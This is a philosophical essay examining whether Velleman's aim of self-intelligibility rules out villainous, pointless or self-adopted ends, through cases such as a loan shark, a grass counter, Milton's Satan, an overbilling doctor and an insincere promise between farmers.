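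### Villains in conflict

Perhaps real villains are never as untroubled as these characters. Velleman comes closest to this reply when he discusses the lazy person. He says that someone who thinks of himself as lazy, rather than as easygoing or laid back, disapproves of his laziness, and that a complete self-conception would have to include this disapproval. Being lazy while condemning laziness is not altogether intelligible. The same is true of Cohen's morose reflection on his own selfishness, and would be true of a lender who thought of himself as cruel.

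Velleman's reply, however, depends on the agent's own disapproval, and the loan shark thinks of himself as tough. A defender might object that "cruel" is the accurate word and that an agent who wants to understand himself should use it. But the loan shark already admits that he enjoys frightening people who can't pay. He has the facts right and doesn't object to them, and wanting to make sense of himself does not make him disapprove.

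The reply is still plausible as a generalisation about people. Those who do terrible things often make excuses, which suggests that they see something to excuse, although some excuses are meant only to avoid punishment. But this suggests at most that consistent villains are rare, and the objection requires only that one could exist. If one could, then an agent who aims at making sense can have villainous ends and meet the standard while pursuing them.

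How common such people are does matter to Velleman's hope that the aim will gradually change what people want, because it can influence people more when their motives conflict. Yet conflict doesn't always favour decency. Cohen's Mafioso is in conflict, since he is tempted to run. But doing the hideous thing makes more sense for him than running, because his code explains most of his life and the temptation explains only one bad night. He would understand himself better if the temptation never came back. It is also odd for Velleman to rely heavily on inner conflict. He denies that it is the characteristic failure of agency, because, as Schapiro notes in their exchange, he thinks that nonhuman animals suffer from it too.

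A defender can add that most people have a good deal of affection and sympathy, so a villain's scruples will usually fit the rest of his psychology better than his vices do. That may be true of most villains. But Williams thinks the rationality of being moral depends on whether a person has sympathetic concern for others, and one attraction of Velleman's theory, as Hazlett explains it, was that it would avoid this. If the case against villainy rests on the villain's own sympathy, Velleman loses this advantage. A loan shark with no sympathy then has no reason to be kinder, as Williams would have said, unless his need to live among other people gives him one.

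## The person devoted to one strange end

The loan shark can easily make sense of himself, because greed and cruelty are familiar motives. But a person might care only about something that seems pointless, and perhaps some ends are so odd that nobody could make sense of himself while pursuing them. If so, the aim of making sense of oneself excludes at least those ends. Three philosophers, for other purposes, have invented people who help to test this.

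Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls thought a person's good depends on the plan of life that would be rational for him, and he accepted that counting grass would be this man's good if the man could enjoy nothing else and could not change.

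In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what he wants it for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything and that he just wants it.

Warren Quinn imagines a man in a peculiar state that disposes him to turn on any radio within reach. According to Boswell's *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (2018), the man isn't trying to hear anything or to bring about anything else.

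Whether these people make sense to themselves depends on the kind of intelligibility meant. Causal intelligibility requires only that an agent's psychology explain his action, while evaluative intelligibility also requires that he see some good in it.

### When wanting it is enough

Velleman takes the phrase "making sense" from theoretical inquiry, so an action can make sense to an agent without seeming good to him, just as a storm can make sense to a meteorologist. A strong desire that the agent knows he has will usually be enough to explain what he does.

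The grass counter meets this condition easily. If he finds himself kneeling in a park with a notebook, he knows that he loves counting grass and that the park has plenty of it. Rawls expected other people to be surprised by him and to look for another explanation, such as an early aversion to people that makes him count grass to avoid them. If that were true and he didn't know it, he would misunderstand himself. But once he found out, he could go on counting and understand why.

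A defender of Velleman might repeat the complaint about Gibbard's Caligula, that his desire explains everything he does but is itself unexplained. Many ordinary desires are like this, though. A woman who loves the sea may have no idea why, but she still understands why she has driven to the coast. Even if an unexplained desire does leave something unintelligible, Velleman's standard is comparative, so the grass counter would need an alternative that made more sense. He enjoys nothing else that would explain his spending the afternoon differently.

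This comparison implies, oddly, that the aim of making sense of oneself counts against a strange end that is isolated but supports one that has taken over a person's life. A solicitor with a family, a garden and many friends might also have an urge to count grass that he can't connect with anything else about himself. He would understand himself better without the urge, just as the lender who spared people with small children would without his scruple. But the grass counter would understand himself much less well if he stopped.

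Anscombe raised a difficulty about the man with the saucer that matters even on the causal reading. If he insists on having the mud, we need to ask what he means by having it. He might want to hold it, keep it in a cupboard, or own it while it stays in the field. Until he can say, he doesn't know what would count as getting what he wants, so his desire can't explain much of what he does. But his answer need not mention anything good. If he wants the mud on his kitchen table, that explains why he is carrying it through the hall.

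Radio Man's case depends on how he turns the radios on. If his hand reaches the switch before he has noticed the radio, the movement is like the reflex that saved the falling glass. But suppose he knows about his tendency, sees a radio in a hotel room, and turns it on, thinking that this is what he does with radios. He knows what he is doing and can explain it, much as a man who refuses wine can explain that he doesn't drink. On Velleman's theory, his tendency can therefore be a reason to turn on the radio. Quinn thought it gave him no reason at all, which is surely the more natural view.

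The causal reading does exclude some actions. Boswell discusses a man called Dave who knelt in the road one night in front of an approaching car. Dave said later that it had "seemed to make perfect sense" to him. But when the driver stopped and asked what he was doing, Dave had no explanation, and he still had none twenty-five years later. Boswell adds an imaginary version in which therapy reveals that Dave was unconsciously praying for forgiveness. That motive would explain his kneeling, but it could not have made the action intelligible to him at the time, because he had no access to it. In both versions Dave acts without knowing of a motive for what he does, whereas a person with a very strange motive can know perfectly well that he has it.

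### When the agent must see some good in it

The evaluative reading belongs to an old view called the guise of the good, which philosophers trace back to Plato. On this view, anyone who acts for a reason sees some good in what he is doing. Anscombe defended a version of it. In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling summarises her as holding that a series of questions about why someone wants a thing must end in an answer that presents the thing as desirable, after which there is no point in asking again.

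The man with the saucer of mud gives no such answer. Anscombe suggested several he might have given: the mud is a symbol of something, there is something delightful about it, or he would like to have something to call his own. Any of these would help, but repeating that he just wants the mud would not.

Boswell separates two ideas of intelligibility that are easily confused. Anscombe seems to have thought that talk of wanting something with nothing desirable about it makes no sense to anyone, much like a grammatical but nonsensical sentence. Quinn's example concerns what an agent can see in his own action. Quinn's idea is the closer rival to Velleman's, since Velleman's aim is also to make sense to oneself.

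Radio Man fails the evaluative test because he has no idea what the point of turning on radios is. The grass counter passes it because he enjoys counting grass and enjoyment is a good. If he lost the enjoyment and kept only the urge to count, he would fail for the same reason as Radio Man.

An agent's vague thought that he has a good reason isn't enough to make his action intelligible. Joseph Raz, a leading defender of the guise of the good, said that he couldn't choose to have coffee because he loves Sophocles. Kieran Setiya, a critic of the view, imagined a woman who does drink coffee because she loves Sophocles, and pointed out that learning she considers this a reason doesn't help us understand her. Boswell agrees, but says that she lacks a particular kind of good. If she thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we can see what she is after, though we may wonder where she got the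 idea. If a man said that he was putting a green book on his roof because that would make seventeen, and seventeen seemed to be the number he ought to have, his explanation would not help us in the same way.

### Milton's Satan

So far, the two readings have differed over people whom few philosophers would mind excluding. They also differ over Satan, and his case shows which reading Velleman needs.

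In *Paradise Lost*, after losing his war against heaven, Satan says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thought that this could be intelligible, but that someone could still ask him what good there was in its being bad. She suggested he might answer that goodness is impotent and slavish, and that he values the liberty he keeps by refusing to submit.

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, replied that this is "a rather sappy Satan", who rejects the good only for the sake of liberty and glory. Those are goods themselves, so at heart he still loves the good. Velleman's own Satan wants evil while seeing clearly that it isn't worth wanting. If he came to think it was good, he would merely be a well-meaning fool.

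Much in the poem supports Anscombe's reading. Satan goes on to say that through evil he at least holds a divided empire with the king of heaven, which sounds very like an answer to her question. But just before the famous line he says that all good is lost to him, which is closer to the Satan Velleman describes. Whichever reading is right, Velleman's argument requires only that someone could want a thing as something bad, without seeing any good in it.

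Velleman argues for this by asking what it is to want something. Donald Davidson held that the natural expression of a desire is a value judgement, so a cook who wants to improve his stew would say that improving its taste is desirable. Velleman objects that small children want things long before they have any idea that something can be worth wanting. He grants that to want something is to regard it as something to be brought about, which might loosely be called regarding it as good. But a daydreamer also regards his daydream as true, in a sense, and belief differs from daydreaming by aiming at truth.

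Velleman finds no corresponding aim at the good in desire. He suggests that desire aims at what is attainable, which would explain why people can wish for things they think impossible but can't want them. This leaves room for perverse desires, since a person can want something that he thinks of as bad. He can't similarly believe that he is five inches taller than he really is, because he would recognize the thought as false.

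Someone could accept this account of desire and still insist that a reason for acting must present the action as good. Velleman answers with an example of despair. After a profound disappointment, a man stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, because that seems as absurd to him as any other project. If smashing things seemed good for someone in his condition, he would make a point of not doing it. Yet he acts in light of his despair, rather than merely being moved by it, because smashing things is what it makes sense to do in such a mood.

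"Makes sense" can't have its evaluative meaning here, because the man's despair prevents him from looking for any good in smashing a plate. The same is true of Velleman's Satan. Velleman must therefore mean that despair explains the smashing and that hatred of the good explains the pursuit of evil.

Velleman doesn't quite say this in his 1992 paper, because he treats caring about what makes sense as the same thing as caring about what is justified. Setiya found this perplexing in a critic of the guise of the good. Kirwin calls the resulting position the "guise of the normative" in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*. On this reading, an agent needn't think his action is good, but he must think his reasons support it. Alex Gregory likewise takes Velleman to accept something like a guise of reasons.

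Velleman can't stop at this apparent middle position, even though it might exclude Radio Man, who doesn't think that anything supports turning on radios. On Velleman's theory, a consideration supports an action by helping to explain it to the agent, so if the agent's known motives explain an action, it already has all the support it needs. If Velleman made support the more basic notion, he would be defining reasons in terms of reasons. He would also have to answer Raz, who argued that nothing can count in favour of an action without showing some good in it. Velleman's agent doesn't have to think about support, either. Boswell notes that, for Velleman, agents respond to what in fact justifies their actions but needn't conceive of it as a justification, so the man smashing plates can simply be thinking about how hopeless everything is.

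So Velleman can keep his Satan only by using the causal reading, and then he must also admit Radio Man and the man with the saucer, once that man knows what he wants to do with his mud. The causal reading also seems to admit nearly every end that the evaluative reading does, because people who see good in an end generally want it, and their wanting it explains what they do. Boswell considers a possible exception, a miser who judges that it would be charitable to give his employees bonuses but is entirely unmoved by the idea. On the causal reading, nothing would explain his paying them. But Boswell suggests that the miser doesn't see the value of paying them in the sense that defenders of the guise of the good have in mind, in which case the evaluative reading would exclude him too.

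### A spectator of his own action

Defenders of the guise of the good think something is missing from a person who can explain his action but sees nothing good in it. Kirwin argues for this with examples taken mostly from Setiya. A man who is giving up smoking at midnight smokes a whole pack that evening because he won't be able to tomorrow, although he knows he won't enjoy it. Another runs out of his burning house, leaving his family inside, and admits that the danger to himself does nothing to justify his running. In an example from Gary Watson, a man who believes that sexual desire is the work of the devil acts on it anyway. He doesn't count the pleasure in its favour, since he thinks such pleasure comes from the devil too.

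Kirwin takes these men at their word that they see no good in what they do, though many defenders would say that each must secretly see some. She accepts that they act intentionally, but argues that their actions are defective precisely as intentional actions. If someone asks the smoker why he is smoking the whole pack, he can say that he won't be able to tomorrow. He admits that this is no reason to do it, and if he is asked again, he can only repeat himself. He might even ask himself the same question, as exasperated as he would be with somebody else. He could stop at any time, yet Kirwin thinks he is strangely passive, as though he were noticing himself being moved.

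Velleman could accept much of this. Kirwin holds that an agent's understanding of his action helps make it intentional, and that bafflement undermines this, which is very close to Velleman's theory. Velleman's agent also isn't a spectator in the ordinary sense, because his idea of what he will do helps to bring it about. Kirwin would object that an agent can know and control what he is doing in this way and still not feel fully its author. She thinks he needs to see some good in the action, whereas Velleman thinks he needs an explanation of it.

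Radio Man is good evidence for Kirwin's side. Suppose a neurologist finds the exact cause of his condition and explains it to him. He would then understand his behaviour better than most people understand theirs. But the next time he stood in a hotel room with his hand on a radio, he would presumably still wonder what he was doing it for. If anything, the explanation makes his behaviour seem more like a symptom. Velleman could reply that a symptom continues whatever the patient thinks about it, whereas Radio Man's understanding helps to move his hand. That is a real difference, but Radio Man still wouldn't see the point of turning on the radio.

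Kirwin's own examples are less persuasive, because all three men condemn what they are doing. On Velleman's theory, that condemnation makes their actions harder for them to understand, as the unwilling addict's hatred of her craving does, and this could explain the distance they feel. A better test is someone who sees no good in his action and isn't divided about it, like the man in despair. He seems to throw himself into smashing the plates rather than watch himself do it.

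Kirwin can answer that this man does think his despair supports what he is doing, and that she counts any such support as seeing good in her broad sense. This saves her view from the example, but if despair can supply all the good that an action needs, the guise of the good no longer excludes much.

### Evil ends and pointless ends

Even a stricter defender of the guise of the good will exclude few evil ends, because the good that an agent sees needn't be a moral good, and he can be mistaken about it. The loan shark sees some good in having money, and Anscombe's Satan sees some in his liberty. A torturer who enjoys his work also meets the stricter standard, for the same reason the grass counter does.

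Taliaferro and Knuths begin a defence of the guise of the good with a remark by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, who said that darkness is good and gave Dick Cheney, Darth Vader and Satan as examples. His explanation, "That's power," is just the kind of answer Anscombe wanted from Satan, and it makes the admiration for darkness easy to understand. Taliaferro and Knuths contend that the guise of the good makes wrongdoing intelligible but leaves it wrong and horrific. They therefore don't rely on unintelligibility to exclude evil ends, and a constitutivist who wanted to exclude such ends would need another way to do so.

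A villain fails the evaluative test only if he sees nothing of value in his villainy. Velleman's Satan is like this, and so perhaps is Gibbard's Caligula, if other people's suffering gives him no pleasure, pride or sense of power. But they fail for the same reason as Radio Man, who harms nobody. Both villains could pass with equally wicked ends if they saw some value in them.

The evaluative reading may not even exclude pointless ends. Boswell says that the woman who drinks coffee to honour Sophocles merely has an odd theory about honour, and that we would stop being puzzled if we heard a story about how she came to hold it. The man with the saucer could have an odd theory too, perhaps that mud is holy because people were made from it. Radio Man might come to believe that a silent radio is an insult to the dead. Each would still want exactly what he wanted before, but he would now see some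 good in it. If a machine whose only end is paperclips can have beliefs about value, a similar belief might let it see some good in paperclips.

Anscombe required that the good an agent sees in what he wants really be "one of the many forms of good", a phrase Boswell quotes. But holiness and respect for the dead are plausibly among those forms, and she allowed that an agent could be wrong in thinking that what he wants has that good. So her requirement puts hardly any limit on what a person's end can be, though it does limit the good he can see in it.

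A defender could go further and require the agent to be right about the good in what he wants. That would exclude the holy mud and perhaps much villainy. But it would imply that people who are honestly mistaken about what is worthwhile fail to make sense to themselves, which is hard to believe. The defender would also need an independent account of which things are good, and constitutivists had hoped to derive standards for action from agency without one.

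## The person who adopts a self-conception to fit an end

The loan shark and the grass counter make sense to themselves because their conduct fits characters they already have. But people can also change their self-conceptions, meaning how they see their own motives, traits and commitments. Suppose a doctor wants more money than honest practice brings in. While he thinks of himself as someone who cares for his patients, he will find it puzzling to charge them for treatment they never had. He can resolve the puzzle by billing honestly or by coming to think of himself as a man who takes what he can get.

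On Velleman's theory, the second solution need not be cheating, even though the doctor seems to be changing the description to suit the deed. Thinking of himself as grasping can help to make him grasping, and if it does, his new self-conception is true and his overbilling makes sense. The critics' objection therefore extends beyond the consistent villain to anyone who can acquire a character that suits his end, even if he starts without one.

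### How a self-conception can make itself true

Velleman finds an early version of the idea in the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book *Self-Consistency* was published posthumously in 1945. Lecky discussed intelligent pupils who go on spelling badly despite years of extra lessons. He thought that such a pupil had at some point accepted that he was a poor speller, and that he now misspells words for the same reason that he refuses to steal, which is to be true to his idea of himself. Velleman thinks this is exaggerated, since many things make people honest or bad at spelling, but he hopes it is partly right. He takes from Lecky the thought that someone who wants to understand what he does can either act and then work out why, or avoid doing things unless he already knows why he would be doing them.

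The second way works through expectations, as it did for the man who caught the glass. Another man, at his desk at the end of the day, is tired, thirsty and restless, so he might go home, go for a drink or take a walk. He thinks, "I'm going for a drink," and his wish to know what he is doing then reinforces his thirst, so his expectation comes true partly because he had it. We would ordinarily call his thirst his motive and his expectation his intention. Velleman says even someone who is bound to leave the office can probably do any of these things, "depending on what he writes into his story".

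Traits can develop in a similar way, though more slowly. A man who thinks he is interested in jazz has a reason to go to a jazz club. He listens more carefully there than he otherwise would, and after a few months he may really be interested in jazz. In *Moving Stories*, Ward (2019) describes telling himself in the morning that he is now more of a runner than a pub-goer. In the evening he has to take this into account, because choosing the pub would undermine his new picture of himself.

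An aim at truth can't determine which self-conception these people should adopt. The man at his desk will be right whether he expects to have a drink or take a walk. The same is true of a doctor who could become either of two people.

### The attribution experiments

Velleman supports his account with experiments in which psychologists encouraged people to believe something about themselves and then observed their behavior. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) studied littering by schoolchildren. One group repeatedly heard that they were tidy, another heard that they ought to be tidy, and a third heard nothing about tidiness. The children who heard that they were tidy improved sharply and kept it up. Those who heard that they ought to be tidy improved only moderately, then went back to littering as much as the third group.

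"You ought to be tidy" may sound like a criticism, so perhaps the children responded better to a compliment. Grusec and Redler (1980) addressed this by comparing two favourable remarks. They got children to give some of the marbles they had won in a game to poor children. They then praised some of the children for giving, told others that their giving showed they liked to help people, and said nothing to the rest. When the children played again alone, both remarks made eight-year-olds give more marbles. But when the children later had coloured pencils to share with classmates, only the eight-year-olds who had been told they liked helping gave more.

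Neither remark affected five- and six-year-olds, and both worked equally well on ten-year-olds. Grusec and Redler suggested that the youngest children didn't yet understand what having a trait implies, and that the oldest could infer from praise alone that they had the trait. Velleman reports the direction of these results but not their size, so they are better evidence that self-conceptions influence conduct than that the influence is strong.

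He also admits that "helpful" is a flattering word, and that the children may have wanted to deserve it rather than to understand themselves. He therefore puts more weight on studies of anger, since few people are flattered to be called angry. In Zillman, Johnson and Day (1974), someone provoked the participants, who then exercised vigorously and got a chance to retaliate. Those who waited longer after exercising retaliated more intensely. The researchers proposed that people who had just stopped exercising knew why their hearts were racing, whereas those who had waited longer took their remaining agitation for anger and acted on it. This fits Velleman's theory, but the agitation may simply have made them angrier, in which case they needn't have been trying to match any idea of themselves.

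The critics' use of the theory depends on whether people also act in line with bad opinions of themselves. Aronson and Carlsmith (1962) asked participants to pick out schizophrenics from photographs, all taken from a Harvard yearbook, and gave them invented scores. Some participants' scores showed them failing repeatedly and then succeeding on the last set. When allowed to redo that set, they changed more of their answers than people whose scores had stayed the same, as though they were trying to fail again. Other researchers have replicated this result only some of the time. William Swann found that people with low opinions of themselves tend to choose partners who share those opinions, but choosing such a partner is not the same as behaving badly to be consistent. The evidence that people become worse because they think badly of themselves is therefore fairly weak.

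The doctor needn't think badly of himself, though, since he may call himself shrewd. Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1986) found that selfish and unselfish descriptions of the same activity worked in the same way. They gave students a clerical task and then a questionnaire suggesting either that the students had been helping people study psychology or that they had been earning extra credit. Students who had first thought of the task mechanically, as making marks on paper, tended to accept whichever description they read. They were then keener on future experiments that fit the description they had accepted, whether that meant helping others or getting ahead. Vallacher and Wegner concluded that egoism and altruism arise from similar processes, and Velleman accepts that the process can lead to immoral as well as moral conduct.

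### Is cognitive dissonance robust?

Velleman's most famous evidence concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their attitudes and behaviour conflict. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave people a very boring task and then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who received $1 came to believe that it had been enjoyable, while those who received $20 still thought it was boring. Velleman's explanation is that $1, unlike $20, didn't seem a good enough reason to lie. The people who received $1 therefore couldn't understand why they had called the task enjoyable, so they made sense of it by deciding that they had enjoyed it.

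In 2000, Velleman wrote that researchers had replicated this effect hundreds if not thousands of times. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), he cited it as evidence that people are strongly motivated to conform to their self-conceptions, which he called "perhaps the most robust finding of social psychology". The largest test of dissonance so far gives reason to doubt this.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They used a later version of the experiment, in which researchers vary how free people feel rather than how much they earn. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees, which students generally oppose. The experimenter reminded one group that they were free to refuse and told a second group to begin.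 A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about something else. According to the usual theory, students who freely argued for higher fees should have come to favour them more than students who only followed instructions.

Students reminded of their freedom did not support the policy more than those told to write. On a scale from 1 to 9, their support averaged 2.60, compared with 2.66 among those told to write, a difference of –0.03 standard deviations. The 1983 experiment that the study replicated had reported a difference of 2.40 standard deviations, with only ten people in each group. Support averaged 2.14 among students who wrote about something else, so arguing for the policy seemed to make people slightly more favourable to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

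This result is especially bad for Velleman because he needs the comparison that failed. A student who was free to refuse can't explain his essay by saying that the experimenter told him to write it, so he should be more likely to make sense of it by deciding that he agrees with it. The smaller effect that researchers did find is less useful to Velleman because it has other explanations. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Students who had argued for the policy did report feeling more conflicted than those who had written about something else, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students reminded of their freedom, the more conflicted ones ended up less favourable to the policy, and the researchers found no sign that discomfort changed people's minds.

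Defenders of dissonance theory can reasonably reply that many of the students told to write may also have felt that they had a choice, since they rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups and still claimed support for the theory. They agree that failing to replicate one kind of experiment doesn't refute dissonance theory, which also rests on other kinds. But they list about a hundred earlier studies of this kind, most with fewer than twenty people per group and none with a method and analysis registered in advance, which makes hundreds of small successful studies weaker evidence than Velleman assumed.

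Doubts about dissonance weaken the empirical case for Velleman's theory of action, but they don't answer his critics, who ask what would follow if the theory were true. If people are harder to change than he thinks, fewer doctors will manage to become swindlers, but those who do will understand themselves just as well.

### The limits of wishful thinking

Velleman doesn't think people can become whatever they like by believing it. A man who thinks he is interested in jazz may become interested in it, but thinking he is Napoleon won't make him Napoleon. Even with ordinary traits, the belief is only one of several causes, and it isn't enough without the others.

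The same is true of single actions. A man who says "I'm leaving" will still be in his chair ten minutes later if his reasons for staying are too strong. Velleman counts this as weakness of will, as he would if the lazy person expected to study and then rested. By his standard, wishful thinking is a failure when the wish doesn't come true. When Schapiro suggested that the man who stays in his chair might naturally say he didn't know what he had been doing, Velleman replied that this was exactly his view.

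This limit excludes any self-conception that a person can't live up to, whether it would suit a wicked end or a good one. If a squeamish man decides that he is ruthless, takes a job collecting debts for the loan shark and then can't bring himself to knock on the door, he understands himself less well than if he had admitted to being squeamish. A selfish man who decides that he is a saint fails in the same way when he can't get up on the first cold morning to serve breakfast at the shelter.

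The standard also counts against people who rewrite their pasts. Velleman notes that the participants who came to believe they had enjoyed the boring task must also have deceived themselves about when they came to believe it. If the doctor overbills in January because he is afraid of a debt, and decides in February that he has never cared about his patients, he is wrong about January. But he might stop caring about them from February on, and by the following winter his self-conception could be accurate.

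### A doctor with ten traits

A score, which Velleman does not himself propose, can illustrate how the aim of making sense would apply to the doctor as he changes. The doctor has ten traits. Seven fit the description "carer": for instance, he learns his patients' names, explains things slowly, stays late and worries about difficult cases at night. The other three fit "swindler": he likes expensive things, lies easily and enjoys outwitting insurance companies. He can bill honestly, which fits "carer", or overbill, which fits "swindler". An action's score is the number of items, out of eleven (the ten traits and the action itself), that the description it fits explains.

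If he bills honestly, "carer" explains seven traits and the billing, which makes 8. If he overbills, "swindler" explains three traits and the overbilling, which makes 4. The scores move as follows if his caring traits give way to traits that suit a swindler, one at a time:

| Carer traits | Swindler traits | Honest billing | Overbilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
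| 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

At first the aim favours honest billing, so the doctor's desire for money has to overcome some resistance when he begins to change. His best available score falls from 8 to 6 by the time his traits are evenly divided, when the aim favours neither kind of billing. After that it favours overbilling, and his best score climbs back to 8. If he then wanted to become honest again, he would meet the same resistance as he did at the start, like the lazy person at her rational dead end.

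A defender can fairly say that the doctor's first fraudulent bill was a mistake by Velleman's standard. Velleman's revision of Kant seems to fit this. He holds that practical reason requires people to develop interests and commitments that won't give them reason to act immorally, and that people who develop theirs irrationally may end up with such reasons. The doctor could be one of them. But his score drops only because he acted out of character. A lifelong swindler's score would drop equally if he sent out his first honest bill, and the score of someone who grew up among swindlers and never had to change wouldn't drop at all.

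The score gives every trait equal weight, which is unrealistic. The tie would come later if worrying about patients mattered more to the doctor than liking expensive things, and earlier if money mattered more. The result still depends on how much of his life a description explains, so a defender would have to show that "carer" tends to explain more of a person's life than "swindler" does.

Appealing to stories doesn't decide between the doctor's options, just as it didn't decide between the loan shark's. Ward recounts that Velleman came to think people also want the events of their lives to reach an emotional resolution. A doctor with five traits on each side could reach one either by finishing what he has started or by treating the past year as a lapse and going back to his patients.

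The score also restricts the doctor to two ready-made descriptions, though he could make up his own. Velleman borrows a case from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin about a boy who wants to lie to his parents so he can go on holiday with his friends. Velleman says that if the boy can find a story about the lie that fits his idea of himself, his practical reason condones it. The doctor might likewise think of himself as a good doctor whom the insurers underpay and who takes back what they owe him. If he really resents the insurers and that resentment motivates him, he isn't deceiving himself. He can keep learning names and staying late, and his overbilling will make sense to him without his losing any caring trait.

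At the end of his survey of the experiments, Velleman acknowledges that a moral philosophy built on Lecky's idea will need to explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest, given that people will act as they conceive of themselves. He says he has attempted such an explanation elsewhere. The explanation can't be that honesty fits the agent better, because it no longer does once the doctor has changed four of his traits.

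## The deceiver who lives among others

So far the argument has not depended on what the overbilling doctor's patients and colleagues make of him. Velleman's main explanation of why honesty is more rational does depend on other people. He argues that someone who wants to make sense to himself does better if he also makes sense to others, and that people who try to make sense to one another will gradually come to live in ways that look moral. If Velleman is right, the loan shark's need to live among other people may give him a reason to be kinder, which his own psychology didn't. This is the defenders' best argument that the aim favours some ends over others, and a person who lives among others by deceiving them is a hard test of it.

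### From self-understanding to a shared way of life

Suppose a man at a party holds out his hand to a stranger. If she shakes it, he has greeted her and knows what to do next. If she only stares at it, he is unsure what is going on or what he is now doing. Velleman (2009) says in *Theory*, a chapter of *How We Get Along*, that to find an understandable reply to other people, you may need to understand how they have replied to you, and that for this you may first need to have made yourself understood. The man's wish to understand himself therefore gives him a reason to do things that strangers can understand.

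Strangers will understand him most easily if what he does fits a pattern they already know. Velleman calls these repeatable patterns scenarios, and queuing is a simple example. A man who stood two feet behind a stranger in an empty field would alarm her, but in a post office everyone can see that he is waiting, because people show this by standing there. In his exchange with Clark and colleagues, Velleman compares a community to a troupe of improvising actors, who need to share some scenarios before they can improvise together. A community's shared scenarios make up its way of life.

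The argument so far does not require honesty. In Hazlett's summary, the next step is that people make themselves intelligible more simply, and so more reliably, when they improvise together honestly. A man who offers a widow his condolences because he is sorry can give her the same account of what he is doing that he gives himself, but if he offers them to get a look at her silver, he needs one account for her and another for himself.

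Velleman thinks that over time these pressures favour ways of life with "universality, transparency, and mutuality". Roughly, a way of life has universality if its patterns hold for everyone, transparency if people can see what others are doing and why, and mutuality if people understand one another and know that they do.

The argument for universality is that general patterns make people easier to explain. Someone who accepts a norm against jumping queues can explain with a single attitude why he waits his turn and why he glares at people who don't. If he is also much like everyone else, what he knows about people in general will help him understand himself. Velleman concludes that people have an incentive to converge on a conception of how "we" live.

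Velleman doesn't expect anyone to work out this way of life in advance. People try out clearer and more coherent ways of living, and he expects the results to look like a morality only "in the very long run", a phrase Clark quotes. The step about honesty matters a great deal, because a villain can accept most of the rest of the argument. He too wants shopkeepers and policemen to respond to him in ways he can understand.

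### The insincere promise

Velleman defends honesty most fully in an essay about promises between strangers. Suppose two farmers who have never met before and will never meet again each have a field to harvest. A day's help costs the helper £100 and is worth £300 to the man he helps. If both help, each gains £200. But each is £100 better off staying at home whatever the other does, so both may do so and gain nothing.

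The sums are invented, but they have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, which Velleman uses as his test. He rules out reputation, punishment, friendship and moral scruples to find out how far a person can get with only the wish to understand himself.

A farmer tells his neighbour, "I'll help if you will," but doesn't mean to turn up. The obvious explanation is that he wants the neighbour's help. But the neighbour can see that the farmer would gain by staying at home, so he has no reason to believe him. The farmer knows this, so his offer seems pointless even to him.

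Velleman replies that people often say things without trying to achieve anything. Suppose a man wants the last portion of chili, and someone asks whether there is any left. He may say no and edge towards the fridge, or he may blurt out that it's in the fridge, because that is what he believes. The lie makes sense as a way to get the chili, and the truth as an expression of his belief. Similarly, an offer of help can express an intention to help. A farmer who has that intention can easily explain his offer, and his neighbour can believe him, on the assumption that he wouldn't do something he couldn't explain.

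If sincere offers are believable, a false one might work. The neighbour can foresee this, the liar can foresee that the neighbour will, and so on, in what Velleman calls "a dizzying spiral". The liar can say only that he is "taking a shot at being trusted", without knowing how likely he is to succeed. The sincere farmer has a simple account of himself that stays the same however long he thinks about it. Velleman concludes that sincerity makes more sense, although he allows that lying may make sense when the gains or losses are extreme.

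The sincere farmer still has to turn up when the day comes. Velleman points out that the farmer will have to deal with himself again, though never with this neighbour. If he drops his plans whenever they become burdensome, he will lose his grounds for expecting to do what he intends, and he needs those grounds to do things like buy a ticket for a trip next month.

This is a good reason to keep a commitment one meant to keep, but it doesn't count against the farmer who never meant to help. He intended to stay at home and did, so he can go on trusting his own plans, and the case against him depends on the spiral.

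### Hinchman's accomplice

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, grants that an agent needs a stable understanding of what he is doing, one that someone else could share. But he denies that this other person has to be the one the agent is deceiving.

On Hinchman's reading, the spiral begins because the liar tries to see his strategy from his neighbour's point of view. The neighbour could understand the strategy only by seeing through it, and then it would no longer work. But suppose the liar explains it to his brother, who will share the profit. The brother understands that they are trying to get a field harvested for nothing, but this is no reason to abandon the strategy, because nobody is trying to fool him. The liar doesn't need a real brother, as long as he can imagine recruiting an accomplice.

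Hinchman thinks Velleman confuses objectivity with universality. An agent's understanding of his strategy can be objective if someone else could share it, even if not everyone could. Hinchman concludes that Velleman hasn't given "the slightest reason" to prefer honesty.

This may be too quick, because the spiral in Velleman's essay is also about whether the lie will work, and an accomplice can be just as unsure of that. The brother might ask why the neighbour would believe the offer, and the liar has no good answer, since the neighbour is just as clever and knows what the liar stands to gain.

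But a person can know what he is doing without knowing whether it will work. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker each try to guess what the other will do, and each knows that the other is guessing. If the goalkeeper dives left, he still knows that he is trying to save the penalty. The liar also has a reason to try. If his offer makes his neighbour even one percentage point more likely to help, it is worth £3 to him, and he loses almost nothing by making it. Trying to be trusted is therefore a good explanation of what he is doing, and Hinchman is right that a deceiver can make sense of himself, with or without an accomplice.

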